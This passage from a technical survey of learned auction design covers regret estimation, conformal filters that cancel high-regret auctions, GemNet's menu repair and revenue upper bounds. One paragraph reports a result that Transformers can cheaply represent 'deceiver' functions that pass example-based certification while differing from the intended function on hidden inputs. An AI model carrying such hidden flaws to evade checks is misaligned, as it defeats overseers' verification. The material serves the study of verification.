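where $\kappa$ is an upper limit on the probability density of any bidder's value and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. A rough calculation recovers this rate. Let the grid spacing be $1/(\kappa\sqrt N)$. A given rival's value then falls between two neighbouring grid points with probability at most $1/\sqrt N$, which makes about $\sqrt N$ of the $N$ samples per rival and at most about $n\sqrt N$ jumps in total. Dividing by $N$ gives $n/\sqrt N$. The gradual changes add an error about as large as the spacing, which is the term with $\kappa^{-1}$. For two bidders with uniform values and 10,000 samples, the expression is 0.03 before the hidden factors.

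The proof also has to bound the sampling error for all pairs of values and reports at once. It uses the *pseudo-dimension*, which measures how many sampled points a family of functions can fit in arbitrary patterns of high and low. This serves the same purpose as the capacity term in the theorem for RegretNet, but the family is far smaller because it contains only the possible lies within one known auction, rather than every auction that a network with 21,300 parameters could represent.

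Balcan and colleagues prove similar results for several other formats. The error grows with $n^{3/2}$ in the generalized second-price auctions that search engines use for advertising slots, and with $nm^2$ in two common auctions for $m$ identical units. They also give a greedy method for choosing the points, which does not require dispersion but may be hard to implement.

They did not apply the method to neural auctions. The utilities in a RegretNet auction have no jumps, but the proof would need a limit on how steeply they can rise between grid points. The grid's size is the larger obstacle. With ten items and a spacing as coarse as 0.1, the grid has about 26 billion points, and the estimator has to compare pairs of them.

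### Why no sample can bound the worst case

Balcan and colleagues exclude dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. They write that it is a worst-case notion that does not depend on the distribution of values, so one cannot measure from samples how far a mechanism departs from it.

Sampled profiles alone cannot bound a mechanism's maximum regret. Suppose an otherwise ordinary second-price auction gives a favoured bidder the item free if she reports above 0.9 while her rival's report lies in a window one millionth wide near 0.7. At those profiles, a favoured bidder with value 0.8 can gain 0.7 by exaggerating. A sample of 10,000 profiles has a 99% chance of containing no rival report in the window, in which case even a perfect search for profitable misreports at every sampled profile returns the same results as for an ordinary second-price auction. The window can always be narrower, so no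 sample size is large enough to rule out every such flaw. Bounding maximum regret requires either an assumption about the mechanism, such as a limit on how fast regret can change between profiles, or an analysis of its rules.

Choosing the test profiles deliberately helps only to a limited extent. In *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, Milionis and Pires (2026) consider a tester who can submit any bids to a mechanism but can't see inside it. Each bidder has a single private value and a finite set of possible bids. With $n$ bidders and two possible bids each, finding a lone violation can take on the order of $2^n$ queries, even if the tester uses earlier answers to choose each query.

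A weaker question takes far fewer queries to answer. Milionis and Pires call an allocation rule $\epsilon$-far from incentive compatible if its outcome would have to change on at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of all bid profiles to make it incentive compatible. With $n$ bidders, distinguishing a truthful rule from one that is $\epsilon$-far takes about $n/\epsilon$ queries, up to logarithmic factors, and no tester can do substantially better. For 20 bidders and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is about 2,000 queries, compared with roughly a million profiles. The test fixes random bids for everyone except one random bidder and compares what she gets at two of her possible bids. If she gets less at the higher bid, the rule is not monotone, and the test rejects the mechanism. The number of queries grows with $n$ because the violations may all involve a single bidder.

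A truthful mechanism always passes the test, so a rejection proves a violation. A pass is weaker evidence, because the mechanism may still need changes at almost 1% of bid profiles to become truthful. That percentage counts all profiles equally, regardless of how likely they are or how much a bidder could gain by misreporting.

A trained network may need little extra capacity to contain hidden flaws like these. No theorem shows this for learned auctions, but Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, prove a related result for networks that answer yes or no. They ask how many correct input-output examples it takes to establish that a learned function equals the intended one. Their proof divides the inputs into $2^t$ blocks and constructs, for each block, a deceiver that differs from the intended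 function only inside that block. One example can expose at most one deceiver, so certification takes at least $2^t$ examples. A Transformer needs only one extra attention head and six extra internal coordinates to represent any of these deceivers.

The result shows that ordinary architectures can represent such functions, but it does not show how often training finds them. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also trained Transformers to recognise correct binary additions. Some models passed extensive checks without an error but still made mistakes on a large held-out test set, often on different inputs for different models. These findings apply only partly to auctions, because an auction can be strategy-proof without matching any particular target, and a single lie may expose a flaw at many profiles.

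A verifier who can read a mechanism's rules avoids the limits of sampling, but the computation may still be intractable. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* proves that, when participants act through known proxies, deciding whether a compactly described mechanism is exactly strategy-proof is coNP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Computing a participant's average gain from manipulation is #P-hard. These worst-case results are consistent with the integer programs that verified five-bidder, single-item auctions in under two hours.

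## Rejecting outcomes whose predicted regret is too high

Bounds on expected regret describe an auction's average over many profiles, but a seller also has to decide whether to go through with each particular auction. Lotan, Talgam-Cohen and Romano (2024), in *Conformalized Strategy-Proof Auctions*, trained RegretNet for two bidders and three items and tested it on 10,000 profiles. Regret averaged 0.011, but the maximum was 0.164 and kept rising as they tested more profiles. They therefore propose cancelling any auction in which a bidder could probably gain too much by lying.

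A second model predicts the regret of each auction from the bids. *Conformal prediction* then corrects for the model's errors by measuring how wrong its predictions tend to be on held-out examples and adding a matching safety margin to new predictions. *Online Auction Design Using Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification with Applications to E-Commerce* (2024) instead applies the technique to bidders' unknown values, and *Auto-bidding under Return-on-Spend Constraints with Uncertainty Quantification* (Han, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies it to bidding software that doesn't know what an advertising slot is worth.

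### The acceptance rule

The seller chooses a limit $\ell$ on regret (for example, 0.035) and an error rate $\alpha$ (for example, 1%). Here, the regret $r$ of an auction is the largest regret of any bidder at that auction's profile. The paper calls this "maximal regret", but it is not a maximum over all profiles. The procedure has four steps.

1. Train a model that takes the bids and predicts each bidder's regret. Let $\hat r$ be the largest of these predictions.
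2. Take $K$ new profiles for calibration. For each, compute the actual regret $r_k$ and the score $e_k = r_k - \hat r_k$, which is positive if the model predicted too little.
3. Sort the scores, put $\infty$ at the end of the list, and let $\hat q$ be the entry in position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(K+1) \rceil$.
4. When new bids arrive, accept the auction's outcome if $\hat r + \hat q \le \ell$, and cancel it otherwise.

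Suppose a seller has nine calibration auctions and accepts an error rate of 20%.

| Auction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted regret | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.025 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| Actual regret | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.011 | 0.031 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Score | −0.002 | 0.001 | 0 | −0.005 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.010 | −0.001 |

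The position is $0.8 \times 10 = 8$, and the eighth-smallest score is 0.006. With a limit of 0.035, the seller accepts any auction with predicted regret of at most $0.035 - 0.006 = 0.029$. She cancels an auction with predicted regret of 0.031, even though that is below the limit.

The proof is short. If the calibration auctions and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution, the new auction's score is equally likely to take any position among all $K+1$ scores. In the example, it exceeds 0.006 only if it ranks ninth or tenth out of ten, which has a probability of 20%. In general, it exceeds $\hat q$ with probability at most $\alpha$. Now suppose the rule accepts an auction whose regret is above the limit. Then $r > \ell \ge \hat r + \hat q$, so $r - \hat r > \hat q$, and therefore

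$$\mathbf P[\,r > \ell \text{ and the rule accepts}\,] \;\le\; \mathbf P[\,r - \hat r > \hat q\,] \;\le\; \alpha.$$

Lotan and colleagues call an auction that meets this condition *statistically strategy-proof*. The proof places no conditions on the auction network or on the accuracy of the regret model. A poor model makes $\hat q$ larger, so the seller cancels more auctions. If the model predicted the same regret for every auction, she would have to accept all of them or none.

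The proof has two practical consequences that the paper doesn't mention. An error rate of 1% requires at least 99 calibration auctions, because with fewer the rule picks the infinite entry and cancels everything. The seller can also change her limit without recalibrating, because $\hat q$ doesn't depend on $\ell$.

### What the filter removed, and what it cost

Lotan and colleagues tested the rule with independent uniform values, an error rate of 1%, and 10,000 profiles each for calibration and testing. In the main version, the regret model shares layers with the auction network, which changes how the auction trains. A separate regret model, which needs only the bids, works with an existing auction.

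| Bidders, items | Auction | Limit | Accepted | Revenue | Average regret | Largest observed regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | RegretNet | none | all | 0.93 | 0.007 | 0.039 |
| 2, 2 | Filtered, shared layers | 0.025 | 89.2% | 0.92 | 0.004 | 0.020 |
| 2, 2 | Filtered, separate model | 0.025 | 93.7% | 0.92 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
| 2, 3 | RegretNet | none | all | 1.41 | 0.011 | 0.164 |
| 2, 3 | Filtered, shared layers | 0.035 | 94.4% | 1.38 | 0.007 | 0.032 |
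| 3, 5 | RegretNet | none | all | 2.93 | 0.023 | 0.121 |
| 3, 5 | Filtered, shared layers | 0.055 | 93.4% | 2.67 | 0.009 | 0.055 |

The filter did better than its guarantee in the two-bidder tests, where none of the roughly 9,000 auctions accepted in each test exceeded the limit. If the measured regrets are exact, the share of accepted auctions above the limit is below 0.04% with 95% confidence, while the theorem allows 1%. The theorem's bound is loose because it counts every large underprediction as a failure, even when the actual regret is within the limit, as when the prediction is zero and the regret is 0.010.

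Revenue appears to fall by 1% with two items, 2% with three and 9% with five, but these figures leave out the cancelled auctions. The paper doesn't state this, but it follows from the standard deviation reported for five items, which is 0.38 and would be at least 0.7 if the 6.6% of auctions that were cancelled had counted as zero revenue. If the seller earns nothing from a cancelled auction, her average revenue is the listed revenue times the acceptance rate. She then earns less than with RegretNet by about 12% with two items (7% with the separate regret model), 8% with three and 15% with five.

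Another problem with the five-item comparison is that its two rows must describe different networks, presumably because the shared layers changed the training. If both rows described the same network, the cancelled 6.6% of auctions would need an average revenue of 6.6 to account for the difference between 2.67 and 2.93. Five items worth at most 1 each cannot bring in more than 5 from honest bidders, since RegretNet never charges them more than their items are worth. Some of the fall in revenue and some of the fall in regret therefore come from the change of network and not from cancelling auctions.

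### The disputed revenue comparison

Lotan and colleagues justify the filter partly on the grounds that AMenuNet, a learned auction that is exactly strategy-proof, earns about 45% less revenue than their method. But in their comparison for two bidders and two items, AMenuNet earns 0.43, which is 53% less than the filtered auction's 0.92. Separate Myerson auctions earn 0.42 and separate second-price auctions earn 0.28.

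The low figures come from a different setting. Curry and colleagues give 0.833 for separate Myerson auctions with two bidders and two uniform items, almost exactly twice the 0.42 in the comparison. The source is evidently the AMenuNet paper, *A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design* (Duan, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which reports 0.4398, 0.4265 and 0.2882 for the same three methods. These match the low figures when truncated to two decimals. Each bidder's value for an item in that experiment is uniform between 0 and an upper limit that depends on random features of the bidder and the item. The upper limit averages 0.5, so bidders value the items half as much on average as in the tests of the filter.

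Duan and colleagues also tested a regret-trained network, CITransNet, in that setting. It earned 0.4461, so exact strategy-proofness cost about 1.4% of revenue there.

The next table compares the methods on values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For three items, the learned strategy-proof auction is AMenuNet. For two items, the table uses 0.876, the figure Jiang and colleagues give for the best strategy-proof auction so far. The Myerson figures for the larger settings are the known revenue per item times the number of items.

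| Bidders, items | Filtered, accepted auctions only | Filtered, cancelled auctions earn nothing | Separate Myerson auctions | Better strategy-proof auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 0.92 | 0.82 (separate model: 0.86) | 0.83 | 0.876 |
| 2, 3 | 1.38 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.31 |
| 3, 5 | 2.67 | 2.49 | 2.66 | not available |

On accepted auctions, the filtered network earns about 5% more than the better strategy-proof auction. That advantage disappears with two and three items when cancelled auctions count as zero revenue. With five items, the filter earns less than separate Myerson auctions, which need no training and are the best strategy-proof comparison in the table. A seller who can sell the items another way after a cancellation would do better, but the paper doesn't specify what happens to the unsold items.

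The baseline network is also weak. Its average regret with two items is 0.007, while Dütting and colleagues reported regret below 0.001 and revenue of 0.878. The baseline's revenue of 0.93 is well above 0.892, the proven limit for strategy-proof auctions. With a better-trained network, the filter would probably have less to remove and less extra revenue to keep.

### What the 99% refers to

Lotan and colleagues describe the guarantee as a 99% probability that an accepted auction's regret does not exceed the limit. Their proof shows only that, across all auctions, including the cancelled ones, the probability of an auction being both accepted and over the limit is at most $\alpha$. Among accepted auctions, the share over the limit can therefore be as high as $\alpha$ divided by the acceptance rate.

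In the reported tests, the difference is small. With 89.2% of auctions accepted, 1% of all auctions is 1.12% of the accepted ones. The difference grows when the seller sets a strict limit and cancels most auctions. If she accepts only 2%, half of those could exceed her limit without contradicting the theorem. A seller who wants 99% of accepted auctions to stay within her limit would have to calibrate for that directly.

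The guarantee also limits how often violations occur, but not how large they are. A seller who runs 1,000 auctions could see up to ten accepted ones over the limit on average, and regret in those ten could be 0.04 or 0.4. The violations may also be concentrated among certain bidders. If the regret model consistently underpredicts regret for bidders with a rare combination of values, such a bidder may be able to profit by lying every time she takes part, even while the overall violation rate stays below 1%.

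### Calibrating with estimated regret

The second step of the procedure needs the actual regret of each calibration auction, which nobody can compute exactly for an ordinary RegretNet. The natural substitute is a search for profitable misreports. The paper gives the search settings for training (ten starting points and 25 steps of size 0.1) but not for calibration or testing.

If a search is used to estimate regret throughout, the theorem still holds for estimated regret, so the gain that this search would find rarely exceeds the limit in an accepted auction. But the regret model is trained on the same kind of estimate, and the test also uses it to measure success, so neither would reveal a profitable lie that the search misses. If a search found 70% of the regret in every auction, roughly the average share in the networks that Curry and colleagues certified, a limit of 0.035 on estimated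 regret would amount to a limit of 0.05 on actual regret. For a network like the re-tested RegretFormer with ten items, where the usual search found less than 2% of the regret that a better one did, the limit would give very little assurance about actual regret.

Certified regret would solve this for small auctions, though Lotan and colleagues don't propose the combination. They present their filter as an alternative to certification, which restricts the size and design of the network. Only the calibration set would need certificates. The regret model could still learn from estimates that take little compute, because its accuracy doesn't affect the guarantee, and new auctions would need no solver. At the solve times Curry and colleagues report for two bidders and two items, certifying both bidders at 99 profiles would take about 22 minutes. The solver would still have to be able to handle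 the auction network.

### Cancellation as part of the mechanism

Bidders face the trained auction and the filter together, and the filter's decision depends on their bids, so the combination is a new mechanism with its own regret. Lotan and colleagues define regret only for the trained auction and do not analyse the combination. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover lies that work by changing the filter's decision.

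Suppose a bidder would earn 0.30 in the trained auction by reporting honestly and 0.34 with her best lie, so her regret is 0.04. The filter correctly predicts that this is too high and cancels the auction, so an honest report now earns her nothing. If she can bring the predicted regret below the cutoff by slightly underreporting one value, the auction goes ahead and she earns, say, 0.28. Her regret in the combined mechanism is then at least 0.28, seven times her regret without the filter.

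With two bidders and two uniform items, the winners value the items at no more than 1.33 in total on average, so revenue of 0.92 leaves at most about 0.2 for each bidder. The shared-layer filter cancels 10.8% of auctions. If a bidder could always prevent a cancellation with a small lie and earn 0.2, cancellations would add roughly 0.022 to her expected regret, three times the 0.007 that RegretNet had without a filter. The true effect could be much smaller, because some cancellations may be impossible to prevent and the filter also blocks some lies that would have been profitable before. Measuring it would require searching for profitable lies against the combined mechanism, where utility drops to zero at the cutoff and gradient steps give little guidance.

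Bidders might also want to cause a cancellation. If the seller offers the same items again later, a bidder who expects to lose could submit bids with high predicted regret and hope for weaker competition next time. Bids of either kind would break the assumption that new auctions resemble the calibration set. Switching to a strategy-proof auction after each rejection would recover some of the lost revenue, but a bidder could still use her report to influence which auction takes place.

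## Mechanisms made exactly strategy-proof by construction or repair

A filter that cancels auctions gives bidders a new reason to adjust their reports, because its decision depends on those reports. A designer can avoid this by writing each bidder's menu without using her report. Her report then serves only to pick the menu entry that is best for her.

### Why a fixed menu rewards honesty

Suppose the rival reports 0.5, so the seller offers a bidder two entries: nothing for free, or the item for 0.5. The bidder values the item at 0.8, so the entries are worth 0 and 0.3 to her. The mechanism gives her whichever entry is better according to her report, so she gets the item if she reports above 0.5 and nothing if she reports below it. An honest report gets her the better entry, and a lie can only get her one of the same two. A bidder who values the item at 0.3 faces the same entries. She gets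 nothing if she reports honestly, but would pay 0.5 for the item if she reported a value above 0.5.

The general argument is just as short. With the rivals' reports fixed, let the menu contain bundles $\alpha^{k}$ at prices $\beta^{k}$, and let $k(b_i)$ be the entry that the report $b_i$ leads to. Then

$$\max_k \big[v_i(\alpha^{k}) - \beta^{k}\big] \;\ge\; v_i(\alpha^{k(b_i)}) - \beta^{k(b_i)}.$$

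The left side is the bidder's utility from reporting truthfully, and the right side is her utility from reporting $b_i$. The inequality holds whatever numbers are in the menu, so a badly chosen menu can reduce the seller's revenue but can't make lying profitable. A first-price auction isn't strategy-proof because the item's price is the bidder's own bid, so a lie changes the menu.

Restricting the search to menus does not exclude any strategy-proof mechanism. *GemNet* relies on a 1979 theorem by the economist Peter Hammond, which shows that every strategy-proof mechanism can be described by such a menu. The menu lists every outcome the bidder could reach by changing her own report while her rivals' reports stay fixed. In a strategy-proof mechanism, a truthful report must give her the best outcome on that list, because otherwise she could gain by lying.

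### One bidder: RochetNet

RochetNet, the one-bidder network of Dütting and colleagues, uses the menu entries as its trainable parameters. Each entry has a price and a probability for every item. An extra entry always offers nothing at a price of zero, so an honest bidder cannot lose by taking part.

The choice of the best entry jumps from one entry to another, which gradient training can't handle, so training replaces it with softmax weights. If two entries give the bidder utilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and the softmax multiplies utilities by 10, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. With a factor of 100, the better entry gets almost all the weight. After training, the auction picks the exact best entry. Any error from the approximation therefore affects revenue but not the incentive guarantee, whereas RegretNet's guarantee depends on how well training went.

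This works easily when values add up across items. When a bidder can value every bundle separately, an ordinary menu network can't handle the bundles one by one, because 50 items make about $10^{15}$ of them. *BundleFlow* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2025) extended learned menus to this case, again for a single bidder, with a network based on diffusion models.

### Several bidders: affine maximizers

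With several bidders, each bidder's menu may depend on the other bidders' reports, but the bidders' choices must not assign the same item to two of them. If two bidders both value an item at 0.8 and both menus offer it for 0.5, both may choose to buy it.

An *affine maximizer auction* avoids this by choosing one allocation for everybody. It keeps a list of complete allocations $a$, gives each one a boost $\lambda(a)$, and gives each bidder a positive weight $w_i$. It then picks the allocation $a^*$ with the highest score

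$$A(a) = \sum_k w_k v_k(a) + \lambda(a)$$

and charges bidder $i$

$$p_i = \frac{1}{w_i}\Big[h_i - \sum_{k \ne i} w_k v_k(a^*) - \lambda(a^*)\Big],$$

where $h_i$ is the highest score any allocation could reach without counting her values. Her utility comes to $(A(a^*) - h_i)/w_i$. Her report doesn't affect $h_i$, so she wants the allocation with the highest score at her true values, and honest reporting leads the mechanism to pick it.

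With one item, equal weights and a boost of 0.5 for leaving the item unsold, the highest bidder wins if she bids more than 0.5 and pays the higher of 0.5 and the rival's bid. This is Myerson's optimal auction for uniform values. AMenuNet, the learned affine maximizer from the previous section, uses a network to choose the weights, the boosts and the list of allocations.

The restriction matters even with one item. Suppose bidder 1's value is uniform between 0 and 1, while bidder 2's has density $2v$, so high values are more likely. In Myerson's optimal auction, bidder 1 faces a price of 0.668, 0.788, 0.897 or 1.000 when bidder 2 reports 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0. Each increase of 0.1 in the report raises the price by less than the one before, from 0.120 for the first to 0.103 for the last. When the two bidders compete for the item, an affine maximizer can only charge bidder 1 a price that rises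 linearly with bidder 2's report, so it can approximate this rule but can't match it.

The loss is easier to see with several items. *GemNet* compares the learned rules for three bidders and three items when bidders 2 and 3 each value every item at 0.2. AMenuNet gives bidder 1 the second item even when she values it at zero, if she values the other two highly enough. A better rule would leave that item for bidder 2 or 3.

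### GemNet: separate menus that must fit together

GemNet gives each bidder her own menu, as RochetNet does, and then repairs conflicts between the menus. For each bidder, one network produces the bundles and another the prices, and neither takes her own bid as input. Each menu has 300 entries, or 1,000 when the auction has more than five items, and always includes the empty bundle at a price of zero. The menus are *compatible* at a profile if the bidders' best choices together allocate at most one unit of each item. If the menus are compatible at every profile, the auction is strategy-proof.

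Scaling down the allocations whenever an item sells twice would fix the overselling but destroy strategy-proofness. A bidder's chance of getting the item would then depend on whether her rival also chose it, and the rival's menu depends on the bidder's own report. She could profit from a report that makes the item too expensive for the rival.

Training instead discourages conflicts with a penalty. The loss is negative revenue plus a multiple of

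$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i,k} z_i^{(k)} \alpha_{ij}^{(k)} - (1 - s_f)\Big),$$

summed over items $j$ and averaged over profiles. Here $z_i^{(k)}$ is the softmax weight on bidder $i$'s entry $k$, $\alpha_{ij}^{(k)}$ is the probability of item $j$ in that entry, and $s_f$ is a small safety margin. If two bidders' weighted choices give them an item with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the penalty for that item is $0.3 + s_f$. The multiplier on the penalty grows during training. GemNet then keeps the highest-revenue version of the network whose rate of conflict on 200,000 test profiles is below 0.1% or 0.5%, depending on the setting.

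A low rate of conflict would be a weak guarantee for the same reasons that low average regret is. GemNet removes the remaining conflicts by changing prices.

### Price changes from integer programs

The repair uses a grid of possible values. For every grid point of the rivals' values, an integer program adjusts the prices in one bidder's menu. For each of the bidder's own grid values, it computes what the rivals would choose and marks the entries in her menu that conflict with those choices. It then searches for the smallest total price change that makes a compatible entry her favourite at each of her grid values.

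In an example with one item and two bidders, bidder 2 values the item at 0.7, and bidder 1's menu prices it at 0.65. Bidder 2's price depends on bidder 1's report.

| Bidder 1's value | Bidder 2's price | Does bidder 2 buy? | Does bidder 1 buy at 0.65? | Does bidder 1 buy at 0.72? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.62 | yes | no | no |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | yes | yes (conflict) | no |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | no | yes | yes |

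Only the middle row has a conflict. Removing it requires raising the price by at least 0.05, plus a margin for values between the grid points. With a margin of 0.02, the new price is 0.72, and a bidder with value 0.8 still buys.

A solution always exists, because the program can raise every price until the bidder prefers to buy nothing. With two bidders, the procedure needs to adjust only one bidder's menu. With more, it adjusts one menu at a time, accounting for the menus it has already repaired. When the auction runs, it takes the network's menu for the rivals' actual reports and adds the price changes from the nearest grid point. That grid point depends only on the rivals' reports, so no bidder can influence the price changes in her own menu.

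An auction with two bidders, two items and 100 levels per value requires 10,000 such programs. Each program uses binary variables to mark which compatible entry is best, much as the regret certificates use them to mark which ReLU units are on. *GemNet* reduces the computation with four shortcuts, added one at a time in the table.

| Shortcuts in use | Programs | Binary variables per program | Seconds per program |
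|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 548,866 | 9,771 |
| Skip grid points without conflicts | 3,527 | 548,866 | 9,771 |
| Keep most choices that already fit | 3,527 | 38,312 | 629 |
| Drop entries with negative utility | 3,527 | 373 | 2.93 |
| Use fewer points where the network allows | 3,527 | 28 | 1.09 |

The original programs would take about three years to run one after another, while the reduced ones take about an hour. Entries can be dropped because more than 99% of them usually have negative utility for a given bidder. If the program may only raise prices, those entries stay unattractive and need no variables. In one test, also allowing price cuts raised revenue only from 5.0207 to 5.0271.

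All four shortcuts need a network that is already almost free of conflicts, so the integer programs could not easily replace the training. The number of grid points still grows exponentially. With three bidders and five items, each bidder's two rivals have ten values between them, and even three levels per value give 59,049 grid points.

### From the grid to every profile

Bidders' values will rarely fall exactly on the grid, so GemNet uses *Lipschitz constants* to cover values between grid points. These constants limit how fast a function's output can change with its input. Let $\epsilon$ be the grid spacing, so every profile has a grid point within $\epsilon/2$ in each value. Let $L_a$ and $L_p$ be the Lipschitz constants for the bundle probabilities and the prices.

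The proof has two parts. First, no bidder should switch entries between a grid point and the profiles around it. For this, each integer program makes the favourite entry at a grid point beat all the others by at least

$$s_m = \epsilon + \epsilon L_p + L_a\Big(m v_{\max}\epsilon + \frac{m\epsilon^2}{2}\Big),$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the highest possible value for an item. If the utility of every entry changes by at most $s_m/2$ on the way to a nearby profile, the favourite can lose $s_m/2$ and a competitor can gain $s_m/2$, so the favourite still isn't worse.

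Second, the probabilities inside the chosen entries shift as the rivals' values change. Each bidder's probability for an item changes by at most $L_a\epsilon/2$, so the sum over all $n$ bidders changes by at most $nL_a\epsilon/2$. The margin $s_f$ equals this bound, so the sum stays at or below one.

In the experiments, $L_a$ was usually between 0.00001 and 0.0001. The bundles in a menu are therefore almost fixed, and rivals affect mainly its prices. With a spacing of 0.01, $s_m$ is about $0.01(1 + L_p)$, which is large enough to change prices noticeably wherever there is a conflict.

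The first part of the proof contains a mistake for additive bidders, and the November 2024 version still contains it. The proof assumes that if each of a bidder's values changes by at most $\epsilon/2$, then her value for a bundle also changes by at most $\epsilon/2$. This is true for *unit-demand* bidders, who want only one item, because the probabilities in each of their entries sum to one. But if an additive bidder receives all $m$ items, her value for the bundle can change by $m\epsilon/2$.

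The result holds for two items. A change in a bidder's values can narrow the gap between two entries by at most $\epsilon/2$ per item, or $\epsilon$ for two items, which the first term of $s_m$ covers. With three items, the gap can narrow by $1.5\epsilon$, and the margin may be too small. For example, if the spacing is 0.02 and we ignore the terms for the network's own changes, the required margin is 0.02. Suppose a bidder at the grid point prefers buying nothing to a conflicting bundle of three items by exactly that margin. If each of her true values is 0.01 higher, the bundle gains 0.03 and becomes her favourite. The seller then owes the same items to two bidders, and any rule for settling the conflict could reward lying.

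Replacing the first $\epsilon$ in $s_m$ with $m\epsilon/2$ (for $m \ge 2$) fixes the problem but makes the price changes somewhat larger. The proof as printed doesn't rule out selling an item twice when bidders are additive and there are three or more items, though this doesn't mean that any published GemNet auction does so.

An implementation has to check for the same margin in both shortcuts. As printed, the constraint that keeps a bidder's existing choice requires only that the choice be at least as good as the alternatives, so a bidder who is nearly indifferent at a grid point could switch just beside it. The procedure also skips grid points where there is no conflict, but a conflict could still arise just beside them.

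### What exactness costs in revenue

The table compares GemNet with other auctions for values that are uniform between 0 and 1. Bidders are additive except in the last row, where each wants only one item.

| Bidders, items | Separate Myerson auctions | AMenuNet | GemNet | Regret-trained network | Its reported regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 0.833 | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.908 | 0.0005 |
| 2, 5 | 2.083 | 2.277 | 2.310 | 2.437 | 0.0015 |
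| 3, 3 | 1.592 | 1.632 | 1.675 | 1.681 | 0.0018 |
| 3, 5 | 2.657 | 2.801 | 3.124 | 2.651 | 0.0110 |
| 2, 10 (unit-demand) | – | 1.291 | 1.429 | 1.432 | 0.0049 |

GemNet earns 1.5% to 2.6% more than AMenuNet in the first three rows and about 11% more in the last two. The regret-trained column shows the better result of RegretNet and RegretFormer, although *GemNet* labels it RegretNet. GemNet's largest shortfall against that column is 5.2%, with two bidders and five items. When You and colleagues re-tested RegretFormer in that setting, they found regret of 0.043, so some of the difference is probably revenue that RegretFormer would collect only if bidders reported truthfully.

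GemNet's revenue for three bidders and five items looks unusually high. Its revenue per item rises from 0.56 with three items to 0.62 with five, while AMenuNet's rises only from 0.54 to 0.56. The regret-trained network earns less than separate Myerson auctions despite its relatively high regret, which suggests that it was poorly trained. The printed margin may also be too small in this setting. GemNet's figure of 3.124 therefore needs an independent check before anyone treats it as what a strategy-proof auction can earn.

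For two bidders and two items, the GemNet paper reports revenue of 0.8979 in its text but 0.878 in its table. The table is correct, because 0.8979 exceeds an upper limit on strategy-proof revenue that was proven in a paper published two years later.

### Upper bounds on strategy-proof revenue

The limit is the 0.892 that Jiang and colleagues proved in June 2026 by combining the honesty constraints. A small example shows how such a bound works. One bidder values one item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be her chances of getting the item when she reports each value, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ her payments. The bidder with value 2 must not gain by reporting 1, so $p_2 \le 2x_2 - 2x_1 + p_1$. The bidder with value 1 must not lose by taking part, so $p_1 \le x_1$. Therefore

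$$\tfrac12 p_1 + \tfrac12 p_2 \;\le\; x_2 - x_1 + p_1 \;\le\; x_2 \;\le\; 1.$$

No strategy-proof auction can earn more than 1 on average here, and a fixed price of 1 earns that much. The bound comes from adding up the constraints with weights chosen so that the payments cancel. Other valid weights give weaker bounds. For example, if the honesty constraint gets no weight, the bound is 1.5, the bidder's average value.

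For larger auctions, Jiang and colleagues train a neural network to find good weights. The network outputs the probabilities with which weight flows from one value to another or leaves the system, and solving a set of linear equations turns these into weights that make the payments cancel. The bound therefore remains valid when training is imperfect, though it is looser. By contrast, a poorly optimised search for profitable lies makes the auction look safer than it is.

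The calculation rounds every value up to a grid point, which overstates revenue. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for uniform values, subtracting the rounding from each virtual value gives a valid bound for the continuous problem. With two bidders, two items and 50 levels per value, this *lifting* step lowers the bound from 0.908 to 0.892. A finer grid also lowers the lifted bound, which was 0.944 with 10 levels and 0.912 with 25.

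| Bidders, items | GemNet | Upper bound | Gap | Regret-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 0.876 | 0.892 | 1.8% | 0.908 |
| 3, 2 | 1.079 | 1.120 | 3.7% | 1.111 |

GemNet may be closer to the optimum than these gaps suggest. In the one-bidder, two-item case, where the optimum is 0.549, the same method gave 0.558 with 50 levels, about 1.6% too high, and 0.552 with 200 levels. For two bidders and two items, the earlier estimate of 0.881 by Kolesnikov and colleagues would put GemNet within 1% of the optimum. But Jiang and colleagues point out that this estimate comes from a discretized problem and is not a proven limit.

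An individually rational auction whose true revenue exceeds the bound can't be strategy-proof, so the bound also serves as a test. RegretNet's 0.878 is within the bound, but the 0.8979 in the text of the GemNet paper and the 0.908 in the mixed column of its table both exceed it. The 0.908's placement in that column is further evidence that it belongs to RegretFormer and not to RegretNet.

A mechanism can pass this test without being strategy-proof. With three bidders and two items, the regret-trained network earned 1.111, just under the bound, despite a reported violation of 0.002. In the auctions with only two possible values, where theory gives the exact optimum, RegretNet exceeded it in six of seven cases. In the seventh, it earned 6.680 against an optimum of 6.722 and still had a violation of 0.009. Failing the test also doesn't mean that bidders can gain much by misreporting. If the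 one-bidder formula from the training section also held for two bidders, revenue of 0.908 against an optimum of 0.892 would imply regret of only about 0.00007.

The lifting step has no counterpart yet for other distributions. For values that follow a Beta(1,2) distribution, which favours low values, the method gives an upper bound of 0.588 on revenue for two bidders and two items, but this bound holds only for the discretized auction. A correction term would extend it to continuous values, but Jiang and colleagues left the term out because they found it too loose on coarse grids. The test therefore does not yet apply to a network's revenue on continuous Beta values.

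### Converting a nearly honest mechanism

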